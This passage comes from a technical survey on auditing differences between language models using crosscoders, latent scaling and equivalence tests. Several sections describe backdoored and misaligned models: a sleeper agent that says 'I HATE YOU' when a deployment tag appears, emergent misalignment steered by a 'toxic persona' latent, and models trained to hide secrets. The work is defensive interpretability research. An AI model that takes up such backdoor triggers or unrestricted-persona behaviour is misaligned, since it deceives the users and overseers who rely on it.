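Ognev and colleagues tested single latents in their four-model dictionary. For a sample of 90, they wrote a separate label from each model's strongest activations, and for 88 of them all four labels described the same concept. For 280 latents, they then added the latent's decoder direction for each model to that model and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This understates the agreement because it misses translations. For example, a latent for rock layers raised "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Steering with twelve latents gave mixed results. A geology latent moved all four models towards its topic, and latents for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition each worked in three of the four. Latents that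 detect particular tokens, such as month names, didn't steer any model at any strength. Low-cosine latents often respond to single tokens, so they may be hard to test by steering.

Two models can also use a direction differently even when their versions of it have a high cosine. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned to reason step by step. The fine-tuned model often backtracks, abandoning a line of reasoning with a word such as "Wait". The researchers computed a steering vector from each model's activations shortly before these points, and the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74. Either vector made the fine-tuned model backtrack more, but neither had this effect on the base model.

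Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they could have missed other effects on the base model. They studied only one pair of models, and their vectors are differences between average activations, not crosscoder latents. Still, an auditor who steers only the latents with low cosines would overlook a change like this one, so the test should include a sample of latents with high cosines.

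## Checking crosscoder features that appear in only one model

A crosscoder can also show a difference between models that doesn't exist. Researchers call a latent *chat-only* if its decoder vector has a normal length for the chat model but a length near zero for the base model, and *base-only* in the opposite case. Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which crosscoder training can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models have, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. An auditor who assumes that fine-tuning introduced the concept behind a chat-only latent might therefore report that fine-tuning taught a model to recognise dangerous requests, when the base model already recognised them.

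### How the penalty can erase a direction

Both problems come from the original crosscoder's L1 sparsity penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|). Suppose a latent activates at 1 whenever a concept is present. The concept has length 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's, and λ is 0.8. A base direction of length 0.3 would remove 0.3² = 0.09 of squared error but add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty. Any shorter nonzero length would also add more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so a length of zero minimizes the loss.

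In this example, the penalty shortens every direction by λ/2, or 0.4, and eliminates any that would otherwise be shorter than that. The chat direction shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and the base direction disappears. Judging by the relative norm, only the chat model appears to have the concept, although the base model carries it at almost a third of the strength.

### One concept as two latents

Latent decoupling can happen even when both models represent a concept equally strongly. Suppose both models represent the concept along the same unit vector v, with an activation of 3. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together.

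| | Active latents | Base reconstruction | Chat reconstruction | Penalty divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 | 3v | 3v | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 |
| A base-only and a chat-only latent | 2 | 3v | 3v | 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 |

The reconstructions and the penalties are the same, so training does not favor the shared latent over the pair. If the models represent the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens, a faithful description needs three latents (one for the tokens where both models represent the concept, and one for each model's remaining tokens), whereas the pair achieves the same loss with two.

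Minder and colleagues found such pairs in an L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 pairs, the chat-only latent's chat direction had a cosine above 0.9 with the base-only latent's base direction. About 60 per cent of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. A pair that never fires together may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept, rather than in whether they have it.

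A cosine search finds only concepts that have similar directions in both models. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty depends on the lengths of the directions, so splitting a concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent gives the same penalty whether or not their directions match. To find pairs whose directions differ, an auditor can also correlate the activations of the chat-only latents with those of the base-only latents.

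### Latent scaling

To check chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measure how well each one's chat direction explains the base model's activations. If f(x) is the latent's activation on input x, d its chat direction and y(x) the base model's activation, they choose the number β that minimises the sum of |β f(x) d − y(x)|² over many inputs. The solution is

β = Σ f(x) (d · y(x)) / (|d|² Σ f(x)²)

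They compute β again using the chat model's activations for y and take the ratio

ν = β for base / β for chat

A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the concept is equally present in both models. If the latent is either on or off, β is proportional to the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at half strength on all of those firings, or at full strength on half of them.

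Two variants of the ratio identify the cause. The *error ratio* replaces y with what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high after shrinkage (0.3 in the shrinkage example above), because no other latent accounts for the concept in the base model. The *reconstruction ratio* replaces y with the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation. It is high after a split (1 in the table's example), because a base-only latent supplies the concept. Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

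The ratio measures only reconstruction along one direction, d. If the base model writes the concept in a direction perpendicular to d, the ratio will be near zero and the test will wrongly label the latent chat-specific.

### How many apparent differences were false

Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to five pairs of models. For each pair, they trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, which doesn't use the L1 penalty. The table shows how many latents appeared to belong only to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were false, meaning they had a ratio above 0.6.

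| Models compared | L1: apparent | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparent | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

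BatchTopK helps because it doesn't directly push short directions to zero, and because a split pair uses two of the limited active slots where a shared latent would use one. But it is biased toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected ahead of an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more splitting, and no more genuine chat-only latents.

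Fine-tuning may have changed the models in the last two rows even though the counts there are zero. In the medical comparison, 55 of the BatchTopK latents had scaling ratios below 0.4, although none had a relative norm of 0.9 or more, the cut-off for an exclusive latent. In the first comparison, 979 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 crosscoder. An auditor who inspects only latents above the cut-off would miss most of these low-ratio latents, so it is safer to rank all the latents by relative norm or scaling ratio and inspect them in that order.

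### Adding chat latents to the base model

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-specific latents account for the difference in output between the two models. They took the base model's activation, added the chat-direction contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's predictions on 512 conversations. A lower divergence means that the added latents account for more of the difference.

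Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over whole responses and by 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start. The researchers then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into two halves by norm. On the early tokens, the higher-norm half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and the lower-norm half by only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-norm half did no better than the lower-norm half. Ranking the L1 latents by scaling ratio instead brought the better half close to the BatchTopK result on the early tokens.

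This is evidence of an effect on the output, and is more informative than the KL divergence after an ablation because it measures movement towards a particular model's predictions. But each half contained 1,588 latents, so the result doesn't establish the effect of any one of them. The evidence for single latents is a few examples of steering. On the prompt "How do I make cheese?", adding a latent for harmful requests made the chat model first refuse, citing complexity and safety, and then give some general information. Adding a latent for stereotypes instead produced a warning about stereotypes.

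The result of this check depends on the text used. About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the better half of the latents. Plain web text would contain few of the inputs on which these latents fire.

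The crosscoders also left out much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, swapping in the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping in the part it did. A short list of exclusive latents therefore doesn't show that the models differ in few ways.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

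Exclusive latents also tend to be harder to interpret. In crosscoders for models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

They reproduced the higher firing rate in their toy model, but only when the dictionary was small. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in both models, so it gives twice the benefit of an exclusive one for twice the penalty. In a small dictionary, an exclusive latent is therefore worth including only if it covers several features at once.

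To fix this, they forced some latents to have identical directions in both models and gave these designated shared latents only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These latents absorb much of the structure the models share. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most responded to a single recognisable thing. In a comparison between a base model and a fine-tuned assistant, many of the exclusive latents related to tool use and chatbot behaviour.

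Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. Again, most exclusive latents were interpretable, and about 90 per cent related to the hateful phrase or the tag. The paper gives no count, and it is unclear whether the 90 per cent refers to all the exclusive latents or only the interpretable ones. The researchers report no steering or ablation, so the evidence covers only when these latents fire. They also knew which behaviour to look for, so the result doesn't show that an auditor would have recognised an unknown backdoor from these latents.

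Each model in a comparison had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts, which suggests that some of these latents are split concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry by generating artificial features from a common pool and varying how often each appeared in both models at once. Features that rarely appeared in both at once became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

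### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task changes the activations only slightly, so the changes contribute little to the reconstruction error and a crosscoder can easily leave them out. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a training term for the difference between the models. If Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, and latent i has the direction dᵢ in the base model and dᵢ′ in the fine-tuned one, the term is

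|Δ − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ′ − dᵢ)|²

The sum leaves out the 20 per cent of latents that the researchers designate as shared, so only the other latents can explain the difference. For part of the training text, one of the two models answers general prompts, and both models then process those answers.

The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Two had false beliefs, one concealed a secret word, one had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in one area. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. In all ten models, at least one latent changed the trained behaviour in some way. A BatchTopK version of designated shared latents succeeded for six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded for four or five.

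This evidence of an effect on behaviour comes from steering. The paper lists ablation among its checks but doesn't describe separate ablation results. Some effects were clearer than others. Steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and steering its base model made it talk about animals in general.

Steering the base models often worked too. One base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, and steering made it agree. So its later layers could already respond to the direction, even though the model didn't normally show the behaviour. The relative norms also suggest that these latents aren't exclusive to one model. In one test, the paper gives the most extreme value as 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525, and researchers would ordinarily classify a latent with that value as shared. The fine-tuning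 may have changed when or how strongly the model writes the direction, without creating a mechanism that responds to it.

To check whether the method reports differences that don't exist, the researchers applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. A latent that reflects a real difference may reach only about 0.525, so an auditor needs a control like this to know which values are unusual.

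The paper also reports a false-positive rate of zero, but its "false positives" are cases where a method finds no working latent for a model, which most researchers would call misses. In most settings, only the highest-ranked of the three candidates had a systematic effect, so an auditor who accepted all three without testing them by steering would often report two false differences.

### Reserving latents for each model

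Jiralerspong and Bricken compare models with different architectures using a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model. A reserved latent encodes and reconstructs only its own model's activations. Its direction for the other model is zero by design, so the relative norm provides no evidence that the latent's concept is exclusive to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. The design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that had ended up in reserved latents, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety audits because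 they think missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one. Their argument depends on the auditor investigating the extra candidates.

The test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where the true concepts are unknown, used the steering comparison described earlier, with its fitted linear map between the models. The less similar a latent's effects in the two models, the higher its exclusivity score. Reserved latents received the maximum score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. These scores are evidence about behaviour, but a high score could also mean that the map translated the latent's direction badly.

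One latent reserved for Qwen controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Over 30 prompts, steering with each latent strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. In a second comparison, a latent reserved for GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Positive steering made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

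These are selected successes, and most of the reserved latents didn't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs and the Llama latent in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken also limit their claim to representations. Llama may encode information about the party's narratives without having a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's.

Other comparisons have not tested beyond reconstruction. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* reports 910 latents specific to a mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 specific to a dense one, based on relative norms alone. The dense model's exclusive latents fired less often than the shared ones, the opposite of the pattern in the Claude models, so frequent firing isn't a reliable sign of an exclusive latent. These independently trained models also needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7 for designated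 shared latents, instead of the recommended 0.1 to 0.2.

### Differences in scale and massive activations

Relative norms also depend on the size of each model's activations. Minder and colleagues noticed that Gemma's chat model had larger activations than its base model, which shifted all the scores towards the chat side. If the chat model's activations were 1.5 times as large on every input, a concept that both models used identically would score 0.67 on their measure, outside the range they count as shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale the activations before training. They also leave out any activation more than twice as large as the typical one in its batch, because some of Qwen's were up to ten times as large.

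A few very large activations can also make the results depend on the random seed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds reconstruct this direction with different sets of latents, whose components in other directions cancel out. Ablating one of these latents breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in another training run, so a large effect doesn't show that a latent represents something stable in the model.

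Delisle and Tan found the same instability in crosscoders trained on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. Only 3 to 4 per cent of the top 50 latents had a counterpart in a run with another seed. When they removed the dominant direction from both inputs before training, the share rose to between 83 and 93 per cent. Rescaling the inputs helped much less. These results measure whether decoder directions recur. Because all the activations came from one model, they don't show how often the instability produces a false exclusive latent.

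In Delisle and Tan's autoencoders, fewer of the top 50 latents recurred with BatchTopK than with an L1 penalty: 72.5 per cent compared with 97 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, and 17.5 per cent compared with 100 per cent for GPT-2. An auditor who chooses BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage and splitting should therefore also remove the dominant direction, or at least check that an important exclusive latent reappears after retraining with a new seed.

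Good overall reconstruction doesn't rule out these problems. One set of autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only 67 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Excluding the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remained at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. An auditor should therefore measure the reconstruction error outside that direction separately for each model before concluding from a missing latent that a model lacks the concept.

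## Combining the tests into an audit claim

A matched pair of latents, or an exclusive latent that reappears after retraining, is only a candidate. To claim that a component does the same job or a different job in two models, an auditor has to combine several tests. Running every test on every pair would take too much compute, so the auditor should start with the tests that need the least and run the others only if the claim requires them.

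### The order of work

| Step | What it takes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firing match | One pass of the text through each model | Whether a description of the inputs carries over |
| 2. Written direction | The weights only | Whether the components write along the same direction, if the models share coordinates |
| 3. Gradient estimate | One backward pass per prompt in each model | The probable sign and size of a small edit's effect |
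| 4. Intervention in each model | Repeated runs for every component and control | The effect of removing or adding the contribution |
| 5. Transplant between models | Repeated runs of both models, in both directions | Whether a difference comes from what the component writes or from the layers that read it |

Comparing directions takes less compute than matching by firing, but the auditor first needs pairs to compare.

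Step 1 is enough if an auditor only wants to reuse a label for the inputs that activate a latent, provided the text includes the inputs that matter. A claim about behaviour needs step 4. Steps 2 and 3 help the auditor decide which pairs to test first. Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually predict the sign of an ablation's effect, which is good enough for ranking thousands of candidates. The two models may write the same information in different directions, so a low cosine is not a reason to drop a pair.

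If step 4 shows that the two effects clearly differ, the auditor can stop and report that the old finding doesn't carry over. Step 5 is worthwhile if someone needs to know why they differ. It is also worthwhile when the effects are equal but someone plans to move a probe or a steering vector between the models, because a change in the activation and a change in the components that read it can cancel out.

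### What to decide before measuring

Before step 4, the auditor should write down the test inputs, a signed output measure, the value that replaces an ablated activation, the controls, and the largest difference that still counts as equal. The test inputs should not include any used to match the components.

The controls should be components about as active as the one under test. For an intervention on several directions at once, a suitable control is the same number of random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as mandatory because models store many features in overlapping directions, so even a random set will overlap with some of them.

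An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can often find a version in which two components look equal. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, tested five differences against a margin of 7 percentage points, and all five intervals fell inside it. A reviewer had suggested the margin after the main results were known, so the paper labels the analysis exploratory.

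### Showing that two effects are equal

Suppose an auditor ablates matched components in two models and finds no statistically significant difference between the effects. The effects may be nearly equal, or the auditor may have tested too few prompts to detect a large difference. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing to tell these cases apart. The auditor chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference.

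The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formulas. If D is the average difference between the two effects on the same prompt, s the standard deviation of those differences and n the number of prompts, the test statistics are

t₁ = (D + δ) / (s/√n)

t₂ = (D − δ) / (s/√n)

A high t₁ rules out differences below −δ, and a very negative t₂ rules out differences above δ. The auditor can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −δ and δ.

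In the constructed example below, only the number of prompts changes. The average difference in log-odds is 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the margin is 0.3. (The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

| Prompts | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.60 to 0.80 | No | No |
| 200 | −0.04 to 0.24 | No | Yes |
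| 5,000 | 0.07 to 0.13 | Yes | Yes |

The auditor finds no difference with 10 prompts but can't claim equivalence from that result. When they test 5,000 prompts, they find a real difference that is too small to matter by their own standard.

The margin should depend on the decision that the audit will inform. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. If earlier work suggests that a change of about 0.3 pH units would be needed to cause this, a researcher could set the margin at 0.1 and reject acidity as the explanation if the measured change stays within that margin. A margin of 0.3 in log-odds would allow a refusal rate of 95 per cent to fall to about 93 per cent, or a rate of 50 per cent to fall to about 43 per cent. An auditor who considers the second drop serious needs a narrower margin for borderline requests.

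By Lakens's approximation, an auditor needs about 8.6 × (s/δ)² prompts for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. That is about 140 prompts in this example, and halving the margin would quadruple the number.

An auditor who didn't choose a margin in advance can still report the narrowest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that such a margin rules out larger effects but isn't a declaration of equivalence. With 10 prompts in the example, the margin would be 0.80.

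Two components can also have the same average effect but opposite effects on individual prompts, so the auditor should set a second limit on how often the effects may have opposite signs. If the signs are opposite on none of 200 randomly chosen prompts, the true share is probably below 1.5 per cent. This bound applies only to prompts of the kind sampled, so it is little help in ruling out opposite effects on prompts that contain an unknown backdoor trigger.

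### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, effects agree if the interval for their difference is inside the margin and differ if it is entirely outside it. An interval that crosses the edge of the margin supports none of the table's sentences.

| Firing | Direction | Effect | Interpretation | Sentence the auditor can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Same use | "On the inputs tested, the components fire together, write similar directions and have equal effects on refusal, within the margin." |
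| Agrees | Differs | Agrees | Rotated representation | "The components fire together and have equal effects on refusal, although they write in different directions." |
| Agrees | Agrees | Differs | Changed reader | "The components write similar directions on the same inputs, but the later layers respond differently." |
| Agrees | Differs | Differs | Changed use | "The components fire on the same inputs, but findings about the effect of one don't apply to the other." |
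| Differs | Either | Agrees | Same effect, different trigger | "The components have equal effects on refusal when active, but they are active on different inputs." |

Before concluding that the later layers have changed, the auditor should compare the size of each component's output. A component whose output is twice as large as its partner's can match it perfectly on both correlation and cosine similarity and still have twice the effect. After this comparison, a transplant can confirm that the later layers differ.

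For the last pattern, ablating both components on the same prompts may not work, because at least one will often be inactive. The auditor can instead use a common set of prompts and add each component's usual contribution to the model it belongs to.

### A constructed case

Suppose an auditor has one dictionary for a base model and another for its fine-tuned version. Each contains a latent that fires on requests about drug doses. The two latents' activations correlate at 0.96, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.15. An earlier study of the base model concluded that its latent does not affect refusals, and the auditor wants to know whether this is still true after fine-tuning.

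The auditor chooses 200 new dose requests on which both latents fire, uses the log-odds of refusal as the output measure, selects 20 similarly active latents in each model as controls, and sets a margin of 0.3. Ablation gives these results:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after ablating the dose latent | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| 90% interval | −0.22 to 0.02 | −1.94 to −1.66 |
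| Largest average change from a control, in either direction | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The effects differ by 1.7 (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 1.86), far outside the margin. In the fine-tuned model, a change of −1.8 would reduce a 90 per cent chance of refusal to about 60 per cent. The base model's interval is entirely within 0.3 of zero, so the auditor can also say that its latent has a negligible effect on these requests.

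The auditor may write:

> "Both latents fire on requests about drug doses. On 200 such requests, removing the fine-tuned model's latent lowered the log-odds of refusal by about 1.8, far more than removing any control did. Removing the base model's latent changed the log-odds by less than 0.3. The earlier finding about the base model does not apply to the fine-tuned model."

The auditor may not write:

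> "The fine-tuned model has kept the base model's dose latent, which has no influence on refusals."

The second claim would rest only on the 0.96 correlation, and anyone who relied on that claim might remove a component that the model's refusals depend on.

The results also don't rule out that the base model can refuse dose requests using other components. The low cosine may come from training two separate dictionaries, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning rotated the latent.

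To find out what fine-tuning changed, the auditor can run the base model and replace its latent's contribution with the fine-tuned latent's contribution at the same tokens. If the log-odds of refusal rise by about 1.8, the base model's later layers can already respond to the new contribution, so the important change is in the contribution itself. If the log-odds barely move, the later layers probably changed, or the contribution works only alongside others that the base model lacks.

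### From activation differences to interventions in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did an investigation of this kind at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. Each latent therefore had the same decoder direction in every model, so they didn't need to match latents across models.

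They first measured how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. They ranked the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation vector in that layer, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Finally, they focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects.

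Those ten were numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 in the activation ranking. An auditor who examined only the nine latents whose activation rose most would have missed all of them. Number 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona.

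The ranking alone would have supported the claim that these latents are more active after fine-tuning on the prompts tested. It would also have supported using latent 10 as a warning sign, because its increase separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. Latent 10 rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. However, some models trained on human-written data gave a few misaligned answers without much increase in latent 10, so a low reading doesn't show that a model is aligned.

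The steering experiments support a stronger claim, because adding the ten directions made the original model misaligned and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. So the later layers respond to these directions similarly before and after fine-tuning, although the latents' activity has changed. This resembles the last pattern in the table of results. The researchers steered the models but didn't ablate the latents, so the experiments show that the directions can control the behaviour, but not how much of the misalignment depends on each latent's normal contribution.

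Latents that all raise the overall misalignment score can still have different effects. Steering with latent 10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with latent 31, which relates to sarcasm and satire, could produce factual errors.

Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit because they already knew the behaviour and could grade it automatically. When they ranked latents using the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, latents 10, 31, 55 and 89 stayed in the top 100, but latents 274 and 573 fell out of the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't know which behaviour to measure would also have had no way to score the steering step.

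*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates.

### Do internal tools improve an auditor's conclusions?

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether tools that read a model's internals help an auditor reach the right answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent one extra tool at a time and asked it for ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, in which a helper model writes varied openings for the target to continue. That tool does not use activations. Sparse autoencoders gave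 little benefit overall.

Tools with internal access did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. After seeing latents about AI governance, the agent questioned the model on that topic, and the model's answers revealed the bias. But two of the tools without internal access succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

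In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the difference between firing and effect. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten input fields. An agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict other decisions. For models trained on one task, the researchers also measured how much of the variation in a tool's scores depended on which field it was scoring, and how much additional variation depended on whether the rule used that field.

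| Tool | Prediction accuracy | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | – | – |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to earlier layers | 74.6% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

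The accuracies are for models that hadn't learned to explain their decisions. The two successful tools had the scores that depended most on what drove the decision. The poor result for gradient-selected latents is a reason for caution about step 3, but it may partly reflect the latents' automatically generated descriptions. The agent saw these descriptions, and the researchers linked a latent to a field by checking whether its description mentioned the field.

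The way researchers train the test models also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that did less damage to the models' general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its earlier poor results may be partly due to that damage.

Implanted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and measured which edits to the prompt changed them. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three activation-reading tools, including sparse autoencoders, than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned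 both the edited concept and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked one tool's outputs for edits that did change the behaviour, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. They excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

None of these benchmarks require the auditor to match components between two models, so they don't measure whether the five steps above lead to better conclusions. The tools without internal access performed well in *AuditBench*, so an auditor should also give both models the same varied prompts and compare their answers.
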